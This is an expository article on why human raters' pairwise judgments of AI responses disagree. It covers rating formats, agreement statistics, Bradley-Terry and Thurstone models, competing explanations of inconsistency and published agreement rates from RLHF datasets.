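# Noise, order effects and intransitivity in human comparisons of AI outputs

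## What raters are asked and how their answers are scored

Pairwise comparison by human raters is one of the main ways developers find out what people want from an AI system. A rater reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers collect thousands of these choices and use them to train models, in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and to rank competing models.

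Human comparisons suit tasks that have no answer key. Most people can say which of two emails they would rather send, even though nobody can write down a formula for a tactful one. But two raters often choose differently between the same pair, and one rater may choose differently on a second look. The order of the responses on the screen can also affect the choice. Some sets of choices are circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. How inconsistent the answers appear depends a good deal on what raters are asked and how researchers score their answers.

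### One comparison from start to finish

For the OpenAI paper *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to compare short summaries of Reddit posts. In one post, a woman is about to shop for a wedding dress with her future mother-in-law. Her own mother left when she was 14, and she fears that she will cry and offend her mother-in-law. She also has trouble with her bridal party. Summary A mentions doubts about trying on dresses and about the bridal party. It is slightly inaccurate, since the woman never quite says that she doubts whether to try on dresses. Summary B mentions only the fear of crying and offending the mother-in-law, which is accurate but misses the general point of the post. Four raters chose A and three chose B. The researchers picked this pair from ten contested ones to illustrate a hard case, so it is not typical.

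The instructions listed six qualities (essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style) and gave more weight to those near the top of the list, but said there were no hard rules for trading one off against another.

Other projects give raters more detailed instructions. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA dataset of over 40,000 comparisons. Raters put overall helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity, and justified each choice in a sentence or two. They could use a search engine but not a language model. If two responses seemed tied, the guidelines told raters to call the shorter one slightly better, so some of the recorded preferences for brevity come from this rule rather than from the raters' own taste.

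*From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) randomised the responses' A and B labels separately for every example, and *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) randomised their left–right order. A rater may still lean towards the left, but randomising keeps that lean from favouring one system over another.

### The answer options

The simplest format is a forced choice between A and B. Many projects add a scale for the strength of the preference. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), the predecessor of the dataset above, used six steps from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). It left out zero, the tie, to discourage neutral answers and make raters look harder at small differences. Raters had a separate option for pairs in which neither response was worth considering.

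The meaning of a tie varies between projects that allow one. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe a public website where visitors type any prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote. The site provides "tie" and "both are bad" buttons for visitors who are unsure. *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (2026), by contrast, allows a tie only when there is no stable, explainable winner, and raters must not choose it just because they are uncertain. Tie rates from the two projects are therefore hardly comparable.

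Raters can also use strength scales differently. The HelpSteer3 guidelines linked each step to a gap in helpfulness ratings, so that "much better" required a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale. Even so, raters from one contractor mostly expressed strong preferences, while those from another mostly chose options near the middle. Wang and colleagues suspect the two groups were trained differently, though the second group also worked on different and perhaps easier prompts.

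### From answers to a label

A developer who wants a lot of data will buy one answer per pair, as Stiennon and colleagues usually did. If they had done so with the wedding post, the record would show only "A" or "B", depending on which rater got the pair.

For both HelpSteer datasets, the researchers instead collected three to five answers per pair. They kept the three answers closest to one another, discarded the pair if those three spread over more than two points, and otherwise rounded their average to a whole number. A pair with answers of −3, −1, 2 and 3 is discarded, because the closest three (−1, 2 and 3) span four points. Answers of −1, −1 and 1 pass, but their average of −0.33 rounds to zero, so a two-to-one majority of mild preferences counts as no preference. In HelpSteer2-Preference, 22% of the samples came out at zero, and Wang and colleagues excluded them from training as low-confidence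 labels.

Training often also discards the strength of a preference. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, Lambert notes that one early project collected answers on an eight-point scale and then reduced them to a binary signal. He also points out that the winning response only has to be better than the one beside it, so it may still be incorrect.

### What the labels are for

In RLHF, developers use the labels to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score. They then adjust the chatbot so that its responses score higher. A ranking site such as Chatbot Arena instead uses the votes to estimate one score for each model, averaged over whatever visitors asked.

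Both uses usually rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each item a latent score s, a hidden number that nobody observes directly, and turns the difference between two scores into a choice probability:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB)))

If two outputs have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored output a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. These probabilities depend only on the gap, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change them. An analyst fits the scores by finding the values that make the recorded choices most probable.

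The model therefore predicts some inconsistency. With a gap of 1 in A's favor, it predicts that B will win 27% of the time, so a few votes for B are not evidence against the model.

### Four different measurements

"Inconsistency" can refer to four things, and each takes its own experiment.

Inter-rater agreement is how often different people give the same answer on the same pair, so measuring it requires having more than one rater judge the same pairs. *Too Good to Be Real?* had all 100 raters judge each of 400 pairs and averaged agreement over all 4,950 possible pairings of raters. Stiennon and colleagues used less overlap, drawing 10–20% of each rater's questions from a shared pool.

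Self-agreement is how often a rater gives the same answer when shown the same pair again. To measure it, the experimenter has to repeat pairs after a delay, preferably without the rater noticing. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of judgements about paintings, repeated 30 pairs for each rater, with at least ten other pairs between the two showings. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) reviewed research on language processing and found that few studies report self-agreement.

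To test for a position effect, the experimenter shows the same pair again with the sides swapped. Repeating the pair in the same layout would miss the effect, because a rater who always clicks on the left would agree with themselves perfectly. With the sides swapped, that rater chooses the other output every time.

A rater's preferences form a cycle if they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Detecting one takes at least three responses to the same prompt, compared in all three pairings. A rater could have cyclic preferences even if they repeated every answer and ignored the layout. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* also checked each rater's choices for cycles, which is unusual in a single study.

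### Correcting for chance

Raw agreement flatters raters, because people who click at random also agree some of the time. Suppose two raters each pick the left response half the time without reading anything. They will both pick left on 25% of pairs and both pick right on another 25%, so they agree on half. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance real raters cover:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

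Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is the agreement chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. When raters use two options equally often, chance agreement is 50%, so raw agreement of 63% is 13 points above chance out of a possible 50, which gives a kappa of 0.26. Raw agreement of 73% gives 0.46.

The chance level depends on how the researcher codes the answers. Suppose each of two raters prefers model X to model Y on 80% of pairs, and they agree on 73%. If the researcher codes the answers as "X or Y", chance agreement is 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, and kappa is 0.16. Coding the same answers as "left or right", with the sides randomised, gives a chance agreement of about 50% and a kappa of about 0.46. Both figures are correct, but readers need to know the coding to compare them.

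Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to disagreement. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters, with missing ratings and with graded scales. *HelpSteer2* (2024), the ratings dataset that the HelpSteer2 comparisons build on, used kappa instead, giving as the reason that its roughly 1,000 raters seldom judged the same sets of items. Alpha can handle such gaps, so they did not make kappa necessary.

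Researchers often measure agreement on strength scales with a quadratic-weighted kappa, which penalises large differences much more than small ones. This is sensible for ratings, but in comparisons it can penalise two raters who pick the same response as much as two who pick different ones. Scores of 1 and 3 favour the same response and scores of −1 and 1 favour different responses, but both pairs are two points apart. They get the same penalty if it depends only on the distance between scores. A weighted kappa therefore doesn't measure how often raters pick the same response.

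Measured agreement also depends on whether the data was filtered first. For HelpSteer2-Preference, weighted kappa was 0.489 on the raw answers. It rose to 0.843 once Wang and colleagues kept only the three closest answers and removed pairs with a wide spread, and to 0.878 once they also removed the zeros. The 0.89 for HelpSteer3-Preference was also calculated after filtering. Only the raw figure shows how well the raters agreed, because the others describe only the data left after filtering.

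The same filter can mislead people who use the data later. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) held out one rater's answer on each HelpSteer3 pair and checked whether it favored the same response as the others. When the other raters all favored the same response and their preferences were of medium or high strength, the held-out answer always agreed. The paper cautions against reading this as universal agreement, and the filter is probably enough to explain it. The filter allows answers to differ by at most two points, so a rating of 2 can never appear alongside a rating of −1.

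### What ties do to the figures

A tie option changes both the raw agreement and the chance level. Take two raters who each judge 100 pairs, call 20 of them a tie and split the rest evenly between A and B. They both say "tie" on 10 pairs, and only one of them does on another 20. On the remaining 70 they name the same winner 53 times. The raters' views are now fixed, and the researcher can still report any of three results:

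| Treatment of ties | Raw agreement | Chance level | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tie counts as a third answer | 63% | 36% | 0.42 |
| Any pair with a tie drops out | 76% | 50% | 0.51 |
| No tie option, so raters guess | 68% | 50% | 0.36 |

In the top row, the chance level is 0.4² + 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.36. At that level, 63% agreement gives a kappa of 0.42, compared with 0.26 when there are two options. The bottom row assumes that guessing produces a match on half of the 30 pairs where at least one rater wanted a tie. Stiennon and colleagues dropped comparisons on which either party was indifferent, which tends to raise agreement because it removes the closest calls.

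### How often should an honest rater repeat an answer?

Even a rater with a real preference will not always repeat it. Let p be the probability that a rater picks A, and suppose that a second answer to the same pair is independent of the first. The rater picks A both times with probability p × p and B both times with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p). The chance that the two answers match is therefore

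p² + (1 − p)²

A rater who chooses A with probability p = 0.7 gives the same answer on a repeat test with probability 0.49 + 0.09, or 58%. That is only slightly above the 50% expected from random choice, even though the rater favours A by more than two to one. At p = 0.9, agreement rises to 82%. A Bradley-Terry gap of 1, which corresponds to a choice probability of 73%, gives 61% agreement.

The formula also applies to two raters drawn at random from a large pool in which a fraction p of the answers favour A, which makes inter-rater agreement hard to interpret. A rate of 58% could come from identical people who each pick A seven times in ten, or from people who never waver, 70% of whom always pick A while 30% always pick B. Showing pairs to the same people twice, rather than to different people, can distinguish these cases because self-agreement would be 100% in the second.

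The formula is based on the assumption that a rater's answers to the same comparison are independent. A rater who remembers the first answer will tend to repeat it, which raises self-agreement above what the formula gives.

### Easy pairs and hard pairs

Most published agreement figures average over pairs of very different difficulty. Suppose that half of the pairs are easy, with p = 0.95, and half are hard, with p = 0.6. Expected agreement is about 90% on the easy half and 52% on the hard half, or 71% overall. A dataset in which every pair has p just under 0.83 also gives 71%. The average alone therefore can't distinguish a dataset with many nearly settled labels and many near coin tosses from one in which every label has the same moderate risk of error.

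Agreement varies widely in real data. Stiennon and colleagues reported about 65% for their least proficient raters on the hardest comparisons and about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs of responses twice, three days apart, on a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 58.6% for the 29 comparisons they had first marked as only slightly better and 74% for the other 46. These samples are small, and a move from "slightly better" to "about the same" counted as a failure to repeat, so the two-option formula does not strictly apply. Still, because of the gap, the researchers tested their models only on pairs in which raters had called one response much better.

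## Four explanations of why choices vary

Agreement figures and repeat tests measure how much raters' choices vary, but a developer also needs to know why they vary. If raters misjudge which response is better, more votes will help. If they want different things, more votes will only measure the split more exactly. If they are making up their minds as they answer, the question may need rewording before anyone collects more data. And if one person applies different criteria to different pairs, no single scale of quality will fit that person's choices, however many a researcher records.

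### Random error about a shared quality

The psychologist Louis Thurstone worked out the oldest of these explanations in the 1920s, using tasks such as lifting weights and grading handwriting. People shown the same pair on different occasions don't always give the same answer. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone concluded from this that the impression an item makes varies slightly each time around its most common value. The observer picks whichever item makes the better impression at that moment. People will therefore often pick the worse of two handwriting samples when the two are similar in quality, but almost never when they are very different.

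His law turns the share of choices into a distance:

S1 − S2 = x × √(σ1² + σ2² − 2rσ1σ2)

S1 and S2 are the positions of the two items on the scale, σ1 and σ2 are the amounts by which people's impressions of them fluctuate, and r is the correlation between the two fluctuations. x is the share of choices for the first item, converted into standard deviations of a normal curve. In the simplest version, impressions of the two items fluctuate independently and by the same amount σ, so the distance between the items is 1.41σ times x. If people choose the first item 75% of the time, x is 0.67 and the items are 0.95σ apart.

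The correlation r gives comparisons an advantage over separate ratings. Thurstone pointed out that a judge in a generous mood will see both samples as better than usual, and this shared part of the fluctuation cancels when the judge compares them. At the same distance of 0.95σ, the judge chooses correctly 83% of the time if r is 0.5, compared with 75% if r is zero. Thurstone also described an opposite effect, where an unusually fine sample makes its neighbour look worse.

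The Bradley-Terry model replaces Thurstone's normal curve with the logistic function. Bradley (1982) reported in his review *Paired Comparisons* that the two models give very similar results in practice. He credited the mathematician Ernst Zermelo with first proposing the formula, in 1929, for chess tournaments.

Economists reach the same formulas through random utility theory. Each option's utility is the sum of a fixed part and a random part, U = s + e, and the chooser takes the option with the higher total. Normally distributed random parts lead to Thurstone's model, and random parts with a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, lead to Bradley-Terry. Economists often let e cover everything about the chooser that they can't observe, including taste. The random-error explanation is the narrower claim that s is the same for everybody and e is a mistake.

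If that claim is true, averaging works. Suppose one response really is better and each rater identifies it 65% of the time, independently of the others. A majority of five raters is right if three, four or five of them are right, which has probability

10 × 0.65³ × 0.35² + 5 × 0.65⁴ × 0.35 + 0.65⁵ ≈ 0.76

The majority of 25 answers to the same pair is right about 94% of the time. A developer who buys only one answer per pair can still benefit, because a reward model learns from thousands of pairs and the errors on similar pairs partly cancel.

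This calculation applies only when raters' errors are independent and each rater is right more than half the time. If a confident tone misleads raters so that each is right only 45% of the time, a majority of five is right 41% of the time, less often than a single rater.

The random-error view also has a good record outside AI. Bradley wrote that the model usually fitted well in his fairly extensive experience with food and consumer tests. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) collects several independent arguments that lead to the same formula, and includes a proof that no model of pairwise comparisons is simpler, under plausible constraints and on one measure of simplicity. These are good reasons to try the model first, but it can fit a group's overall results without describing any one person in the group.

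Thurstone's law applied in the first place to a single observer. *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* (1928) describes the ideal case as one observer who judges each pair several hundred times. Thurstone thought it safe to extend the law to a group judging handwriting unless the group was "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements". AI developers usually have a handful of answers per pair, from different people, so they rely on the group version.

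### Raters want different things

Such a split appears in the 1952 paper in which Bradley and Terry introduced their model. Two tasters compared roast pork from pigs on three diets, judging each pair of diets five times. One taster chose the first diet in only 1 of its 10 comparisons, and the other chose it in 7 of 10. Together, they chose the three diets 8, 12 and 10 times, and a statistical test on those totals finds no difference between the diets. In his review, Bradley attributed the overall effect to disagreement between the tasters. If they had shared the same preferences, a disagreement this large would occur only once or twice in a hundred such experiments, though the figure is approximate because there were so few comparisons. Averaging their answers would suggest that diet hardly matters, although it mattered a good deal to at least one taster.

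AI researchers associate this explanation with pluralistic alignment, which is work on systems that serve people with different values, and often cite a 2024 paper by Sorensen and colleagues for the idea. Supporters object to treating the minority's answers as errors. If 60% of people want a short answer and 40% want a long one, a majority label marks the short answer as better, even though the other 40% made no mistake. Researchers have proposed personalising models to users, or training reward models to predict a spread of opinion instead of one score.

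*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed catalogue of what raters disagree about. The researchers obtained the individual answers behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, whose publishers had released only combined labels. MultiPref had four raters per pair, and the HelpSteer2 data included pairs that its makers had discarded for high disagreement. The researchers selected pairs on which raters favoured different responses, and left out those on which nobody had more than a slight preference. They drew up a list of ten causes from 100 pairs in each dataset. Three of them then classified 50 new pairs from each dataset to test whether they could apply the list consistently. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.68 on MultiPref and 0.62 on HelpSteer2, which is decent for ten overlapping categories. A pair can have several causes, so the columns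 below need not add up to 100%.

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Asked to act as a database server, one response describes a server and the other prints a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 356 words or 53 on whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A numbered list or headings, for two styles of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
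| Aesthetic taste | Two bean recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | Schrödinger's cat, with or without the Copenhagen interpretation | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Rejecting the physical discipline of pets, or listing acceptable ways to do it | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Declining a garbled sum, or attempting it | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | Refusing to help design a game about overthrowing the US government, or joining in | 5% | 4% |
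| Two kinds of refusal | Two ways of objecting to a loaded question about Latinos | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | A mathematical answer that offers the wrong algorithm | 14% | 24% |

Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. Earlier research found that raters as a group lean towards longer responses, but Zhang and colleagues found that individuals often differ over how much detail they want. They concluded that more than 75% of the disagreements involved factors such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt, and that most came from individual taste rather than mistakes.

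That is good evidence that not all disagreement is error, but it doesn't show that the raters' tastes are stable. The researchers inferred the causes of disagreement by reading the responses, and did not show raters the same pairs again. If one answer is 300 words longer than the other, raters with settled views on length could disagree, but the same rater could also choose the long answer on Monday and the short one on Tuesday. The selection of pairs also favours the researchers' conclusion, because they left out pairs on which everyone was close to indifferent, where random error should matter most.

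In the database example, both raters may want a response that does what the user asked and disagree only about what the user meant. This kind of disagreement is easy to mistake for a difference in taste. Personalisation makes sense when people like different answers, but a clearer prompt or clearer instructions might be enough when they read the task differently.

### Preferences are constructed when the question is asked

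On both views, a rater has a preference before being asked. Survey researchers and psychologists have doubted this since the 1960s. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply these doubts to AI training in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*.

In a classic 1964 study, the political scientist Philip Converse compared the answers that the same people gave to political questions at different times and found low correlations on several issues. Many of these people apparently had no stable opinion and answered anyway. Ghafouri and colleagues call such answers "non-attitudes", an established term, and cite later research suggesting that people give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Adding a "don't know" option to a survey can dramatically change the pattern of answers.

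In a 1995 paper on the construction of preference, the psychologist Paul Slovic described how people often have real reasons for an answer but have not weighed them in advance, so they form a preference from whatever considerations seem relevant at the time. In experiments, people have chosen A over B when asked to pick one, then given B the higher number when asked to rate both. People also choose differently when told a treatment has a "90% survival rate" than when told it has a "10% mortality rate", although the two mean the same thing. The political scientist John Zaller proposed that a person holds many considerations about a topic and answers from those that happen to be on their mind.

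This account fits some AI comparisons well. A rater may never have thought about how a chatbot should answer a question about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A neutral answer can look balanced when the rater is thinking about fairness and evasive when they are thinking about candour, so the same rater can sincerely judge it differently on different days. More effort would not necessarily make the judgments consistent, because the rater may have no earlier verdict to remember.

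Ghafouri and colleagues sort raters' answers into four types along a spectrum from no information about what people value to a great deal. Non-attitudes are at the bottom, as when one person rated the same chatbot greeting 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. The researchers recommend excluding these or giving them less weight. Constructed preferences carry partial information, because they reveal something about which considerations matter to the rater. For these, the researchers advise improving how the question is asked and interpreting the answers cautiously. Measurement artifacts come from a failure of the task, such as confusing instructions or a rater who misreads a response, and the researchers recommend a better task or better screening of raters. Genuine preferences last over time, survive rewording, fit with the person's related attitudes and predict what the person does. The researchers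 would train on these, using pluralistic methods where people differ.

They also propose tests to tell the types apart. Asking the same question again can expose non-attitudes, and rewording it can expose constructed preferences. Researchers can also change the order of presentation or ask about several items that involve the same value. None of these tests will detect raters who understand the criteria differently but consistently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, a second emotionally supportive and a third practical, and all three can repeat their answers perfectly. To detect these differences, a researcher has to interview raters or compare patterns of answers between groups.

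Non-attitudes and constructed preferences are harder to tell apart than the scheme suggests, because in both cases the researcher sees one person giving very different answers to the same item. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish them by the item's content. They call an answer a non-attitude if they see no plausible basis for a preference, as with a greeting, and constructed if they see competing considerations. This classification depends on their judgement of the item, and someone who cares how a chatbot greets them might classify the same answer differently.

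The most serious of several objections the paper answers is that statisticians can already handle these patterns by adding terms for individual raters and items to the Bradley-Terry model, which capture much of the structure the basic version misses. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such extensions exist, but reply that the four types need different treatment and that combining them into one noise distribution hides those differences. They add that the inconsistency in their data was skewed in one direction, with less consistent raters tending to judge prompts less harmful.

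The first reply is better, because an extra parameter will not make a confusing question clear. Noise alone could produce the lean toward permissiveness, so the lean is weaker evidence. A person who answers at random on a scale from 0 to 100 will average about 50. If careful raters put most prompts above 50, random answers will pull the average down, and the least consistent raters will look the most permissive.

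Another objection is that the inconsistency is just inattention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that it persists among raters who pass attention checks and do well on clear items, and that it varies with wording and content. They answer the complaint that repeat tests cost too much by saying that a developer could repeat a small sample of items. They concede that nobody yet knows how common these problems are in working datasets or how much they affect finished models.

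They also accept part of the random utility view. If someone chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, that can count as a weak preference for A, and training on it can be defensible. Thurstone's theory is compatible with this too, since he called his scale "at best an artificial construct" and did not claim that people hold fixed values. But variation caused by context differs from random error. Random errors tend to cancel when many people answer, whereas an effect of wording or layout will not cancel if every rater sees the same wording and layout. The reward model may then learn that effect as though it were a preference.

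### Raters weigh different attributes in different pairs

A person can also have settled preferences, give the same answer every time they see a pair, and still make choices that no ranking of the responses can fit. The psychologist Amos Tversky explained how in 1969. People often compare two options one attribute at a time, and they may ignore a difference that seems too small to matter.

Imagine a rater who cares most about accuracy but disregards a difference of a single minor error. If two responses are within one error of each other, she picks the shorter. She compares three:

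| Response | Minor errors | Words |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 100 |
| B | 1 | 200 |
| C | 0 | 300 |

The difference in errors between A and B is small enough for her to ignore, so she chooses A because it is shorter. She prefers B to C for the same reason. But A has two more errors than C, which is too many to ignore, so she chooses C. Her choices form a cycle, which she will repeat every time she compares these three responses. She has made no mistake by her own standards. Her rule saves effort, and each choice would sound sensible if she explained it.

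Raheja and Pochhi (2026) write in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of training methods, that cycles arise "when different attributes dominate different comparisons". Bradley had noticed something similar in consumer tests. When his model failed to fit, he often found that one or more products had a characteristic the others lacked, which could sway the comparisons that included them. A joke in an otherwise plain answer could have the same effect, since raters may only think about humour when one of the two responses has some.

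A single latent score cannot represent a cycle. If A scores above B and B above C, then A must score above C. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, get around this by giving each response a position in two or more dimensions. In the two-dimensional case, a response has coordinates x and y, and the model replaces the Bradley-Terry score gap with

xA × yB − yA × xB

The same logistic function then turns this number into a choice probability. If every response has y = 1, the formula reduces to xA − xB, the ordinary Bradley-Terry gap. But if three responses are equally spaced around a circle of radius 1, the formula gives 0.87 for A against B, for B against C and for C against A. Each response then beats the next about 70% of the time, a cycle that no model that gives each response a single score can reproduce.

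The case for such general preference models is that they lose little when preferences are orderly and can still describe them when they are not. On a set of cyclic preferences the researchers constructed, their model was almost perfectly accurate, while a Bradley-Terry reward model did no better than guessing. The Bradley-Terry result follows from the algebra, so it isn't evidence of how often people have cyclic preferences. The paper illustrates cycles with fruit and rock-paper-scissors, and cites Tversky's experiment, which later researchers have disputed. The general model can represent the rater's cycle but not her reasons for it. It doesn't copy Tversky's mechanism, because it can change the weight of its dimensions between prompts but not between pairs of responses to the same prompt.

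Cycles in pooled data are much weaker evidence for this explanation than cycles in one person's choices. Suppose one rater ranks three responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each rater's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle because the raters want different things.

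### Why one label per pair cannot separate them

The usual training dataset has one answer per pair and doesn't identify who gave it. Suppose a developer collected a very large number of such answers on a single pair, and 60% favoured A. As in the earlier 70% example, the split could arise because everyone wavers, or because people disagree but each always gives the same answer. It could also arise if 20% of people are certain of A and the other 80% have no preference and guess, since half of the guessers would pick A and add the remaining 40 percentage points.

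| What raters are like | Choices for A | Two raters agree | One rater agrees on a repeat | Would call it a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses A with probability 0.6 | 60% | 52% | 52% | 0% |
| 60% are certain of A, 40% of B | 60% | 52% | 100% | 0% |
| 20% are certain of A, 80% guess | 60% | 52% | 60% | 80% |

The first two columns of figures are identical, so researchers can't distinguish these groups by asking more people once each. They need to ask the same person twice or let raters say that they have no preference.

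Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, proved a general version of this. They describe the answers to a pair with three quantities. The average preference runs from −1, when everyone chooses B, to 1, when everyone chooses A. Persistent disagreement is the variance of individual people's average preferences. The third is the share of answers that would be something other than A or B if the interface allowed it. Anonymous forced choices reveal only the average preference. With a 60/40 split, that average is 0.2, and persistent disagreement can be anything from 0 to 0.96. When two possibilities produce the same split, no statistical test on these labels can guarantee better than even odds of identifying the true one.

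Repeating pairs recovers the persistent part. If D stands for the probability that two answers differ, then

D(different raters) − D(same rater) = persistent disagreement / 2

In the second row of the table, different raters disagree 48% of the time and individual raters never contradict their own earlier choices, so persistent disagreement is 0.96. In the first row, both figures are 48% and persistent disagreement is zero. Letting raters choose a tie makes it possible to recover the share of people without a preference. Saravanan and colleagues therefore argue that a developer needs data on disagreement both between raters and within the same rater before deciding whether to average the disagreement away, personalise the model or ask for more information. They proved the result and checked it only on synthetic data, but the arithmetic does not depend on any particular model of scores.

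Like the earlier formula for self-agreement, it assumes that raters don't answer from memory. Besides differences in values, persistent disagreement can also come from raters reading the instructions differently, or even from differences in skill alone. Suppose everyone agrees about what makes a good response, but half the raters identify the better one 90% of the time and the other half 60% of the time. Average self-agreement is then 67% and inter-rater agreement is 62.5%, and this small gap is due entirely to the difference in skill.

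Finding out what each group of raters wants is harder still. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue for going beyond choices between two responses, and Raheja and Pochhi's survey includes a result that rankings of three or more are necessary. Shirali and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show that anonymous choices from people with different preferences don't determine even the average reward those people would get from a response.

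### What each explanation predicts

The four explanations can all be true at once, even of one rater in one afternoon. She might have a lasting taste for short answers, miss an error, lean towards whichever response she reads first, and switch criteria when one response contains a joke. Mixtures also produce intermediate agreement rates. Suppose 60% of raters want A and 40% want B, but each of them picks the wrong button one time in ten. Self-agreement is then 82%, with the other 18% lost to error. Inter-rater agreement is lower, at 51%, because raters also want different things.

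The predictions below assume that each explanation acts alone and that raters are equally careful and don't remember their earlier answers. Repeat tests can mislead when raters construct their preferences as they answer. Seeing the same wording and layout again may bring the same considerations to mind and make a rater with no settled preference look consistent. The researcher has to change the wording or the order to find out whether the preference is settled.

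| Explanation | Same rater, same pair again | Different raters, same pair | New order or wording | Three responses, all pairings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random error about a shared quality | Self-agreement no higher than inter-rater agreement | Agreement falls as the responses get closer in quality | No consistent shift | Occasional cycles that change direction or vanish on a repeat |
| Raters want different things | High self-agreement | Low agreement where wants conflict | Little change | No cycles within one rater, though the majority may have one |
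| Preferences constructed when asked | Depends on whether the same cues are present | Higher when raters see the same cues | Answers shift with the order and wording | Any cycles change with the cues |
| Different attributes in different pairs | High self-agreement | High if raters share a rule, low if not | Little change unless it draws attention to another attribute | The same cycle, in the same direction, each time one rater repeats it |

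## How often different raters agree

In most published measurements, two people who compare the same pair of AI responses agree 60% to 80% of the time, compared with 50% if they chose at random. The rate varies partly because of real differences between raters and tasks, and partly because researchers made different choices about whom to hire, whose answers to compare and how to handle ties.

### Measurements from 2020 to 2024

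In the summarisation project by Stiennon and colleagues, the usual point of reference, raters agreed with one another on 72% of the pairs they shared. On summaries from a single small model, raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), while the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time (±4 points), even though they had written the instructions. Given those margins of error, the last two figures may not really differ.

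OpenAI's next project, InstructGPT, was a forerunner of ChatGPT and covered many more kinds of request. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the about 40 contractors who ranked its responses agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. The researchers hired a second group from the same vendors without the screening test the first group had passed, and these raters agreed 77.3% of the time. The test was meant to find people who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups and good at spotting harmful text, so there was no particular reason for it to select people who think alike.

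The lowest of the well-known figures, about 63%, comes from Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). The paper introduced HH-RLHF, a public dataset of conversations in which crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. In one part of the dataset they picked the more helpful reply, and in the other they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful one. Anthropic's researchers later judged about 320 of the pairs themselves, and the 63% is how often they agreed with the crowdworkers, not how often crowdworkers agreed with each other. The researchers suspected that these pairs were a poor sample, because their reward model was several points less accurate on them than on the full test set.

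*AlpacaFarm* (2023), which uses language models to imitate human raters, reported a human baseline of 66%, which is how often one rater agreed with the majority of three others. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) had 58 people, mostly graduate students, judge six models' answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions. On the first turn, they agreed with each other 81% of the time if ties were left out and 63% if ties counted as an answer.

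Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote on their own conversations, so Chiang and colleagues asked experts to judge some of those conversations again. Visitors and experts agreed between 73% and 83% of the time. Two experts agreed with each other on 90% of the contests between GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2-13b, and on 79% of those between GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Visitors agreed with experts less often than the experts agreed with each other, by about 14 points in the first set of contests and 1 point in the second. Chiang and colleagues attribute this gap mostly to visitors' mistakes, such as overlooked factual errors. If that is the reason, visitors made many more mistakes in the first set than in the second.

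All these figures describe models that developers have since replaced. The Arena figures go out of date especially fast because, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains, the website chooses which two models a visitor sees and changes the mix as it adds and removes models.

### Measurements since 2025

Zhang and colleagues measured agreement among individual raters' answers in two datasets and found a weighted kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Neither dataset had been filtered for agreement, so these figures are more informative than most.

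MultiPref contains 10,461 pairs judged by 227 raters, according to *ResponseRank* (2025), which used the data for training. Two ordinary crowdworkers and two experts with a graduate degree in a relevant field judged each pair, and about 26% of the answers were ties. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that the two experts on a pair gave different answers 50.1% of the time. Given the share of ties, the experts would agree by chance on a little over a third of pairs, so their kappa is only about 0.2.

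For *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 graduate students made new judgments of 720 pairs from HH-RLHF, with two students judging each pair. The two students gave the same answer 59% of the time when they could choose A, B or neither.

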